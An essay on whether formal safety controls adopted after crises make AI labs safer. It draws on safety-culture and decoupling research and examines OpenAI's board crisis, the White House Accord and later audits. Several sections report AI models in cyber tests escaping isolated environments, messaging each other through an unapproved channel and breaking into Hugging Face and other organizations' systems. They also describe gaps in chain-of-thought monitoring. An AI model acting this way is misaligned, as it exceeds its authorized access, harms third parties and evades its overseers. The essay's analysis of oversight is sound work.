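# Do formal controls adopted after a crisis make AI labs safer?

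## What safety culture is and how a real gain can be told from a paper one

A formal control is a written and assigned safety duty, such as a procedure, a sign-off, an audit, a reporting channel or a committee. Organizations tend to add them after something has gone badly wrong. American companies did so after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, hospitals and nuclear operators have done so after accidents, and frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) have been doing so since 2023. This move from informal judgement to formal controls is called formalization, and it is not obvious that it makes the labs safer.

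The dispute arises because a control can either force attention to a danger or take the place of that attention. It forces attention when somebody has to review the test results by a certain date, sign a conclusion and leave a record that others can check. It takes the place of attention when staff fill in the form, the auditor finds it in the file, and managers come to believe that somebody has dealt with the problem. The first case is a substantive gain, meaning a change in decisions, behaviour or harm that would not have happened without the control. The second is symbolic compliance, where an organization meets the visible requirements but the underlying work doesn't change. (Sociologists call a lasting gap of this sort decoupling.) Both cases produce similar paperwork, so an outsider who sees only the paperwork cannot tell them apart.

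Most of the good evidence comes from accounting, hospitals and hazardous industries. Evidence from AI labs is thinner and much more recent, and findings about nuclear plants or operating theatres may not apply to them.

### A term from Chernobyl

Whether a control works seems to depend heavily on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how people in an organization act when safety conflicts with speed, cost or rank. The phrase dates from 1986, when a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in their review of the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) first defined it, as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. This definition leaves open how much attention a given issue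 warrants. Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants closely, called this the crux of the matter, and the sociologist Silbey quotes her with approval in *Taming Prometheus* (2009).

The IAEA's definition of safety culture includes formal controls. Its experts divided safety culture into the framework that management sets up through policies, clear duties and audits, and the way staff respond to that framework. They considered good practices essential but "not sufficient if applied mechanically". They expected every nuclear operator to read their description and reply that it already did all this, so they attached a long series of questions for organizations to ask themselves and warned against using the questions as a yes/no checklist.

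Chernobyl can support either side. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state. But *Chernobyl*, by the consultancy Aerossurance, summarizes a later account in which the operators had not violated vital operating policies, because nobody had set any out. According to that account, nobody had told the operating organization how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power either. If that is right, the plant had too few written rules as well as poor attitudes to safety.

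The term has since spread well beyond nuclear power, and its meaning has become looser. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, says there is no universal definition and lists several competing ones, including "the way we do things around here". Norway has put culture into law. *HSE and culture*, a guide from the country's petroleum regulator, Havtil, opens with the rule that companies must encourage and promote a sound health, safety and environment culture.

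The sociologist Ron Westrum makes culture more concrete by sorting organizations according to how they handle information, especially bad news. *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, by Geraghty, sets out his three types. In a pathological organization, people care most about power, punish those who bring bad news, and look for a scapegoat when something fails. A bureaucratic organization runs on rules and narrow responsibilities, and it neglects people who bring bad news. A generative organization cares most about performance, trains people to bring bad news, and treats failure as a reason to inquire. The same control could have very different effects in each. Managers in a pathological organization might use a hotline for safety concerns to find people to punish, while those in a bureaucratic one would log the call and route it to the proper department. Formalization plausibly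 pushes organizations towards the bureaucratic type, which would be an improvement for pathological organizations and a loss for generative ones.

### What surveys, observers and records miss

Safety culture is usually measured by asking staff. Silbey objects that a questionnaire adds up individual attitudes, whereas culture lies in what people do with and to one another. There is some evidence that the difference matters. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, used a survey that expands Westrum's three types into a ladder of five. Thirty-one of the 76 staff in a Dutch military helicopter squadron replied. For each of 28 items, they picked whichever of five descriptions best fitted their workplace, without knowing which rung it stood for. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light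 post with its rotor blades. The accident investigation, in which the researchers had no part, attributed the accident to how crews balanced safety against the mission and to their breaking of rules. The survey had rated the squadron as very mature on both.

Antonsen's earlier *Assessing Safety Culture* compared a 2003 staff survey from the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha with two investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004. That survey also failed to indicate what the investigators later found.

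Still, these two cases are not enough to support the phrase "inversely predict". Researchers noticed each case because an accident happened to follow a survey, and units that scored well and then had no accident never got the same scrutiny. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues also cite earlier work that links survey scores to minor injuries at work. It seems fair to conclude that a good score is weak evidence about the chance of a serious accident. Interviews may help. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) found that questionnaires and interviews gave differing pictures of Norway's rail administration, and concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough.

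*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI labs' published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. xAI's framework got 50% for risk culture, with credit for a line about surveying employees. That survey asks staff for their views on future AI developments, such as capability gains and benchmark results, which has little to do with how people behave when safety and speed conflict. The framework got 75% for "speak-up culture" because it promises anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Those promises may be sincere, but the score would be the same if nobody at the company dared to report anything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to interview staff, read governance records and reassess safety culture periodically. They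 worry that even this could turn into "a checkbox exercise".

Watching people work is a more direct way to learn what they do, though people behave differently when watched. Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, put sensors in two intensive-care rooms of a São Paulo hospital. While a human observer was present, staff cleaned their hands on 65% of the occasions that called for it by the observer's count, and 71% by the sensors'. With only the sensors running, the figure was 40%. The observers were doctors in uniform who, as far as they knew, were never recognized as observers. The installation was small and prone to glitches, and part of the study ran during the pandemic, so the exact gap deserves some caution, but the direction of the effect is well supported. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect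 on hand hygiene observation* lists earlier comparisons in which an observer's presence raised compliance by 7 to 34 percentage points, and one in which it tripled the rate.

Official inspections can also miss a great deal. A Union Carbide plant in West Virginia passed a federal safety inspection before its accident in 1985. Silbey recounts that the agency that had inspected the plant later called it "an accident waiting to happen" and cited hundreds of longstanding violations.

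Incident records can measure the wrong thing. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170, BP judged its safety largely by injury rates for individual workers, which were improving. But injuries from slips and falls are a very poor guide to whether a refinery's design, maintenance and management will prevent an explosion. According to the review panel whose findings Silbey discusses, the improving rates made BP wrongly confident. Counts of reported incidents are also hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that danger has increased or that people are reporting more openly.

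### Three tests

A better score, then, is weak evidence that a control has worked. Three questions ask for more:

1. Did decisions change?
2. Did behaviour change at the point of work?
3. Did harm fall against a fair comparison?

A control passes the first test only if it changed something that would otherwise have gone ahead, for example by delaying a release, cancelling a launch or moving money into repairs. Minutes showing that a committee met do not count. The second test is how the people who handle the hazard act on an ordinary day, with no auditor in the building. In the São Paulo rooms, the relevant figure would be the 40%. The third test is what would have happened to similar organizations, or to the same one, without the control.

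The answers can differ. A lab might postpone a release for a month and then ship a model that is no safer. Nurses might clean their hands more often while infections keep spreading by another route. The first test can also miss some of a control's effect, because a strict review may deter people from proposing reckless things, and a list of overruled decisions won't include proposals that were never made. So a control that has never blocked anything may still be useful, but its defenders need other evidence that it matters.

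### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Most claims that a control reduced harm are based on comparing the years before and after it was adopted. But controls are usually adopted when harm is at its worst, so it would have fallen somewhat anyway.

Suppose 36 plants are equally dangerous, and a throw of two dice decides how many incidents each one has in a year. The long-run average is 7 per plant. In a typical year, one plant has 12 incidents, two have 11 and three have 10. The regulator orders those six, which have had 64 incidents between them, or 10.7 each, to adopt a new audit. Each year's throws are independent of the last, so the next year the six plants average about 7, like the rest. Their incidents have fallen by about a third, even though the audit had no effect.

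Suppose the regulator audits only three of the six plants, chosen by lot. If the audit is worthless, both groups drop to about 7. If it prevents one incident a year at each plant, the audited plants drop to 6 and the others to 7. Someone who compared only the before-and-after figures would conclude that the audit prevented 4.7 incidents per plant, when it prevented 1. Real plants differ in how dangerous they are, so luck alone will bring the bad ones only part of the way back to the average. But a lab that brings in new controls just after a scandal is in much the same position as a plant that has just thrown a 12.

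Self-selection is a separate problem. Accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that an organization meets a set of standards, is often voluntary, and well-run organizations have less to fear from applying. If accredited hospitals have fewer deaths, they may simply have been better hospitals already. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same organizations before and after they join, provided they also follow some that have not yet joined. Similarly, an AI lab that invites outsiders to test its models might well have tested them carefully anyway.

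A third difficulty is that severe accidents are rare, while safety, as the psychologist James Reason observed in a passage Silbey quotes, "is defined and measured more by its absence than by its presence". If ten companies each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe in any year, the chance that none of them has one over five years is about 61%. A control that halves the risk raises this to about 78%. A clean record is therefore the most likely outcome with or without the control, so it is only weak evidence that the control works.

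A clean safety record can hide repeated near misses. No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found many close calls when he searched formerly classified archives. In one, a bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968, setting off the conventional explosives in all four of its nuclear bombs. The bomber was in the air as a backup, to guarantee that the United States could retaliate if other forces failed. According to Sagan, this added layer of protection was itself the source of the danger.

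The third test therefore mostly can't be applied to the worst outcomes people fear from AI, so evidence from the labs will have to come from the first two.

### Silbey's objection

Some sociologists doubt that anyone can improve a safety culture on purpose. Silbey argues that culture emerges from everything people in an organization do and keeps changing as they do it, so nobody can install it and count on the result. In Silbey's view, engineers and managers wrongly treat it as a part to fit or a set of attitudes to adjust. Rolfsen's rail study is a small example. After a poor assessment in 2010, the Norwegian rail administration put significant effort into remedies, but a follow-up the next year found that the remedies had organizational shortcomings similar to the ones they were meant to fix.

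Silbey's more fundamental criticism is that the literature promoting safety culture barely addresses power and conflicting interests, and that in practice talk of culture tends to place responsibility on the people with the least authority. After the Texas City explosion, BP named worker fatigue as a root cause, but the review panel traced the fatigue to management, which had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more staff.

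This is a strong objection to culture programmes but a weaker one to formal controls in general, because Silbey gives much credit to regulators, insurers, unions and lawsuits. These work by giving people other than management a stake in safety and the means to press for it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the objection to AI, warning that "culture is not an operating system". But their account of culture also helps answer it. They suggest that culture is a "permitting frame" that can allow a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it. Whether the override holds depends on the organization having agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive and to accept the short-term loss. An organization can put that agreement in writing. A written rule cannot make people care about safety, but it can change what they may safely say and do, and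 habits may follow. Kroll and colleagues base this argument on past disasters and have not measured the effect in AI labs.

They also state that permission to speak is not enough. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold. Pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch, and no rule made the engineers' objections binding.

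## The crises at AI labs and the controls that followed, 2023 to 2026

Two crises at OpenAI led to new formal controls. The first, in November 2023, was a fight over who should run the company. The second came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Other labs then disclosed similar incidents, and in September 2026 six companies signed an agreement at the White House on checks that closely resemble those American companies use for their accounts.

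### The board crisis and the departures of 2024

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its members had no duty to put investors first. On paper, this made the board one of the strongest formal controls at any lab. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

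According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had earlier sent other directors about seventy pages of messages, personnel documents and commentary. In these memos, he accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about internal safety protocols. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, thought the memos confirmed worries they already had.

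The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair, and OpenAI announced the findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman. It found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a short summary, so it is hard to know how the firm assessed the accusation about safety protocols. A board that oversees safety depends on what executives tell it, so a director who thinks the chief executive is misleading the board about safety protocols has concerns about safety as well as trust. Still, the memos give only one side's case.

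Along with the finding, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and more board committees. These may be useful, but they don't address what went wrong in November. The directors had used the greatest power they had, and it failed because staff and investors refused to accept the decision. (The directors gave very little explanation for it, so the refusal may have been reasonable.)

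OpenAI also published a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. According to the newsletter Obsolete, a dedicated team was to track catastrophic risks from the company's models. In 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) says can delay a release over unresolved safety concerns.

Meanwhile, many of OpenAI's safety staff were leaving. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that safety culture had taken a back seat to products. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that by August nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) had gone. John Schulman, a co-founder who led work on alignment (making models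 behave as their developers intend), moved to the rival lab Anthropic that month. Obsolete reports that Lilian Weng, the company's safety lead, left too. The estimate comes from someone who had also left, and some of the staff may have left for reasons unrelated to safety. But hotlines and committees depend on people to raise concerns, and OpenAI was losing some of those most likely to do so.

### The Hugging Face incident

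Most of these controls governed public releases, but the next crisis began inside OpenAI, mainly with a model the company never meant to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that while the company was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, the models got out of an environment meant to cut them off from the internet, passed messages to one another, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, but called it a "warning shot". Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation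 on the same day as OpenAI's.

The first sign came in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent (a model carrying out a task on its own) exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. The team also saw agents getting onto the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to the same unapproved messages, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal system, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed.

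The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message channel or understand the implications of agents communicating with each other. By July 8, the day OpenAI completed the rebuild, agents were back on the internet, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

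Part of this is a failure to pass on information, which a rule requiring the team in May to report what it saw might have fixed. The June decision is harder to explain this way, because the on-call staff knew about the messages and let the test run. OpenAI also apparently had an incident response plan at the time, since it now says it is strengthening its "existing" plan and how it puts the plan into practice. Its wording about its own responsibility varies slightly. In its blog post, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but the technical report from the same day, as quoted by Axios, has "could have".

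OpenAI was also already using software that would probably have helped. This chain-of-thought monitoring reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags anything alarming. But OpenAI used it mainly on its most advanced training runs and on models in use inside the company, which it considered the riskiest work, and it did not cover the tests in question. The models were also running without many of the safeguards in customers' versions because the tests were meant to find out what they could do, which was a good reason to loosen restrictions but did not justify leaving the models unmonitored.

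OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors. A page would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, and those who received the June alert did not.

### Warnings from staff

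In September The New York Times published a more damaging account, which Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the incident, two employees had emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. OpenAI found this same gap after the incident. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages.

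*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, says OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and recognizes that it must improve faster. Those channels do little to answer this complaint, since the two employees took their concerns directly to top executives without result. Staff also said that president Greg Brockman and head of information security Dane Stuckey make many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved.

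OpenAI's explanation of the incident is mostly technical. Training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet the models rarely gave up. The company admits to weaknesses in how staff responded to early signs and escalated them, but it does not mention release dates as a cause.

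These explanations call for different remedies. If warnings got lost between teams, clear rules on who must tell whom should help a good deal. If executives heard the warnings and put the schedule first, the same rules would only get warnings to them sooner. Both explanations could be true, since the observations from May did not reach the leaders who needed them in July, while the emails did reach top executives. Release pressure is probably not the full explanation, though. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces staff concerns about security to before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and set off a commercial race.

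### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already described much of its response a week before its account of the incident, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had a second motive, which was early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. The main changes were these:

- For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August.
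- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools.
- It began tightening its rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.
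- For the most severe alerts, the monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched, so a test that needs 1,000 hours on a chip would need about 200 more for the monitors. The monitoring takes a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing, because much of the company's work falls outside the requirement. A company that only wanted to look careful could usually do so with fewer resources, so the computing power OpenAI devotes to monitoring is some evidence that it means the monitoring to work, though not that people act on the alerts.

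The 30-minute rule looks like the most promising change, because it requires a pause when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. This assumes that the system would have rated the alert as severe, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI also doesn't say how it would treat someone who paused an important run by mistake. Records of how often responders have paused work under the rule, and how often managers have overruled them, would help show whether it works.

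The training pause and OpenAI's delay of Astra's release were real changes in decisions. OpenAI says that the work on safeguards was very costly and delayed its research. But these decisions followed a public disaster, so they are little evidence of whether formal controls would have produced them in a quieter year. Astra's extra monitoring is a partial exception, because OpenAI imposed it after judging, on August 7, that the model might have reached the critical level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI is now rewriting that framework. A version of Astra was publicly available by November.

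OpenAI made another change after the incident that may have the opposite effect. It broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reasonably defends this on the grounds that people can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and that analysts who sit with the engineers know more about the models. But the problem before July was that several groups each had only part of the information. Spreading the analysts out could make that worse unless the new escalation rules work well.

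### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta disclosed one testing incident in August. Google has made similar disclosures, according to the report that 杨 summarizes.

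OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole explanation, because several labs with different managers and different reputations for caution had put very capable models in test environments that turned out to leak. OpenAI has the most incidents on record, more than ten, and experts thought some of them the most troubling, but the count also depends on how hard each lab has looked for incidents.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may already have had better safeguards, or it may have been less cautious, and its public statement isn't enough to tell which.

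### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is about a page long and lists four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models. Each layer closely resembles a part of the system for checking company accounts that developed under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

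| Layer in the Accord | Nearest counterpart in financial reporting |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Internal controls over financial reporting, which management must assess every year |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds | An internal audit department, which New York Stock Exchange rules require, though the Act itself does not |
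| An independent external auditor or evaluator | An outside accounting firm, which at larger companies must also give an opinion on the internal controls |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these | An audit committee of independent directors, which hires and oversees the outside auditor |

The first layer also covers the events of the summer, because companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

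The two systems differ most in enforcement. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison, and the Act created a board to inspect the auditors. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalty and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves room for later laws. Its signatories and supporters disagree about how much it achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished success.

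For now, pressure with legal force comes from outside the Accord. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Axios reports that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its documents. Unlike anything in the Accord, a subpoena can force a company to hand over emails and incident logs.

Firms that sell audits and assurance took an early interest. Within about five weeks, the accounting firm EY had published a guide for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one, and none of the four layers addresses it.

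The government has also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that by mid-October the task force was telling labs to report such incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

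The Accord originally had no deadlines. The task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The independent board committee's meeting to review compliance has the same January deadline, but the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold it, in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

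Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably check. An auditor who arrives that early could push for demanding standards, or could end up approving whatever the company was already doing. The companies have also set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

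## Why organizations adopt rules that do not change the work

A company could probably meet every deadline in the White House Accord without changing how it trains or tests its models. It would need a team, an auditor, a timetable, a board meeting and a written standard, and the standard could truthfully describe whatever the company already does. Sociologists have been explaining since the 1970s why organizations so often adopt rules that do not change their work, and their account predicts that many of the labs' new controls will be paperwork. Other researchers have found that rules can help people do their jobs, and that even a policy adopted for show can later change how people work.

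### Structure for the sake of legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, ask why formal structure kept growing if it did so little to coordinate work. Researchers who looked inside organizations often found that staff broke the rules, that managers never carried out their decisions, and that inspections were too vague to control anything. These findings did not fit the usual theory that organizations have departments and procedures because these coordinate work efficiently.

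They argue that organizations adopt these rules because outsiders expect them. Courts, insurers, investors and governments expect a responsible organization to have certain rules and departments, and consider it negligent if it doesn't. Having them brings trust, money and some protection from blame, whether or not they do anything. A company needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". Economic forecasts serve a similar purpose. Even if nobody reads them, they reassure investors, and managers can point to them as proof that they acted prudently if the plan fails.

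General rules often fit particular situations badly, so following them strictly would slow people down, and checking compliance strictly would create a public record of failures. Organizations therefore keep their formal rules separate from the actual work. Managers delegate to professionals and trust them, define goals as activities rather than results (hospitals treat patients, whether or not they cure them), and inspect the work only lightly. According to Meyer and Rowan, accreditors, boards and government agencies also accept credentials at face value, because that is more stable and predictable than looking closely.

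Meyer and Rowan expect formal rules to differ most from actual work where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate. A frontier lab plausibly has both kinds of output. Customers find out within days whether a new model writes good code, but nobody can easily tell how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a lab will manage its models' safety more loosely than their abilities. They also expect organizations in the same industry to have similar formal rules but different practices, so the Accord's six signatories could all have the same four layers of control and still work very differently.

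Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory and hypotheses for others to test, but presented no data of their own. They took no position on whether organizations do worse overall when their formal rules are decoupled from their actual work, and they thought that public displays of good faith could commit staff to making things work informally.

### Vague laws and easy proof

Laws often make the problem worse. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (1992) studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do. Drawing on a survey of 346 organizations, Edelman argued that employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and other visible signs of effort. Compliance professionals then told managers that the law required these things, and in time many judges came to agree. For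 *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues (2011) read more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence that an employer had acted fairly, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped set the legal standard for their own conduct.

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec described the same process in corporate law just after the Enron scandal, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She explains that American law in many fields reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. But companies can easily copy the outward features of a good programme, and courts struggle to tell a copy from the real thing, especially after the event. In one case, an employee of the supermarket chain Publix had complained informally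 to three managers about harassment. Because the company's written policy named other channels for complaints, the warnings to managers counted for less, and the court held that the company had not known.

Krawiec gives two reasons a company might want a compliance programme that does not prevent misconduct. Breaking the law may be profitable, because penalties are low or regulators miss most violations. Or managers may profit from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. But honest companies have to buy much the same programmes, since courts treat companies without them harshly when something goes wrong. So we can infer little about a company's intentions from the fact that it has a programme.

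There was little evidence that such programmes worked. Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of programme recommended in the federal guidelines for sentencing companies, and none found that it deterred lawbreaking. One compared the conduct codes of 485 corporations with the actions regulators took against them from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. The most recent found that companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeat violations of workplace safety law. The researchers speculated that some companies used the structures to hide managers' involvement or to limit liability.

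A more mundane explanation is that companies already in trouble with the regulator had the most reason to set up a programme. Recorded violations also depend on how often inspectors visit. In a smaller study that Krawiec cites, 57 employees at four large Canadian companies overwhelmingly said that their company's ethics code had not changed their behaviour, and some had never consulted it. This evidence is more direct, though people do not always notice what has shaped their habits. Krawiec's evidence supports the claim that the law was rewarding these programmes without good reason to think they worked, but it is too weak to show that they generally fail.

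### Auditing what leaves a record

Hiring an auditor may not solve the problem, for reasons the accounting scholar Michael Power explains in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor can't redo an organization's work, so the auditor mostly examines the system by which the organization checks itself. That system has to leave records for the auditor to examine. Organizations therefore put effort into producing records and tend to neglect useful work that leaves none.

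Power thought audits could go wrong in two opposite ways. An organization can confine the audit to a special unit while everyone else carries on as before, or staff can begin to work towards whatever the auditors measure. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) quote Power's suggestion that "one prima facie sign of decoupling" is the creation of audit committees, internal auditors and other units to manage the outside audit. By that standard the Accord would look decoupled from the start, because it calls for an internal team and a board committee. But a company that sincerely wanted to check itself would need them too, so this sign isn't much use alone.

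The same limits apply to audits of AI. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a lab ran its tests, recorded the scores and collected the signatures, but it is much harder to confirm that the tests would have revealed a danger. Kroll and colleagues describe current practices for auditing and documenting AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They give an example from another industry, in which Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 had performed well on a military tanker and that this was enough evidence. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the airliner, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and two fatal crashes followed. "Unvalidated" seems a fair word for AI audits, which are too new for anyone to have established the stronger claim that they are useless.

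### Following the rule and missing the goal

Boeing's evidence was flawed in a different way from a No Smoking sign that everyone ignores. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but doing so contributes little to the goal. An AI lab shows the first kind if it skips a test that its own rules require, and the second if it runs the test every time but the test would not catch the danger.

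Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling, in which an organization follows a policy that has little clear connection to its goals, has become more common and more serious than ignoring a policy outright, because growing demands for transparency make policies harder to ignore. They expect means-ends decoupling to make organizations more complicated, keep them constantly reforming, and often divert resources from their main goals.

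The two gaps need different remedies. A surprise inspection may get people to follow a rule, but it won't improve the rule, and it could even make things worse. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014), a study of voluntary sustainability standards, argues that means-ends decoupling is most common where it is hard to see what people do, what causes what, and how well anyone is performing. In such fields, the uniform rules and strong incentives that secure compliance can hinder the goal, because the right action varies from place to place and people need room to work it out. AI safety fits this description well. If the Accord's auditors push all six companies towards the same fixed set of tests, compliance will be easy to check, but the companies may have less reason to look for dangers the tests don't cover.

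Organizations can adopt rules that do not change the work without acting in bad faith. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Funders often demanded a plan. Some nonprofits lacked the skills to carry out their plan, while others planned routinely but struggled to connect planning to their mission. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies. It found that policy and practice diverged in different ways and for different reasons, even among companies under identical pressure. Where nobody coordinated the response across the company, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone choosing it.

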